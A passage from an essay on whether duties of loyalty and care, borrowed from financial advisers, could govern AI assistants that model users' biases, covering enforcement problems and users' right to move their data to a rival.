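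A duty of loyalty wouldn't settle whether an assistant should serve the plan a user made in the morning or what they want at ten, and a judge would have no better way to choose than a developer has. The duty also wouldn't cover honest mistakes, such as misjudging 3 million shift workers. Advisers have a separate duty of care for such mistakes. For an assistant, that might mean testing the bias model on different groups and correcting errors quickly. Neither duty addresses Koralus's worry, because an assistant could serve each user faithfully while making all of them less inventive.

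Enforcement would be harder too. A client who loses $50,000 to a disloyal adviser has account statements and a reason to sue. The takeaway user may lose a few dollars a week and never find out. A regulator, or lawyers bringing a group claim, would have to act for millions of users and would need access to the company's records.

Schmidt's argument adds the condition that users control the power an assistant has over them. On the republican view, without that control they are not free, even if the assistant is perfectly loyal. Clients can dismiss a financial adviser and take their records to another. Users would need a similar right to move the assistant's memory of them to a rival and to leave the bias model behind.
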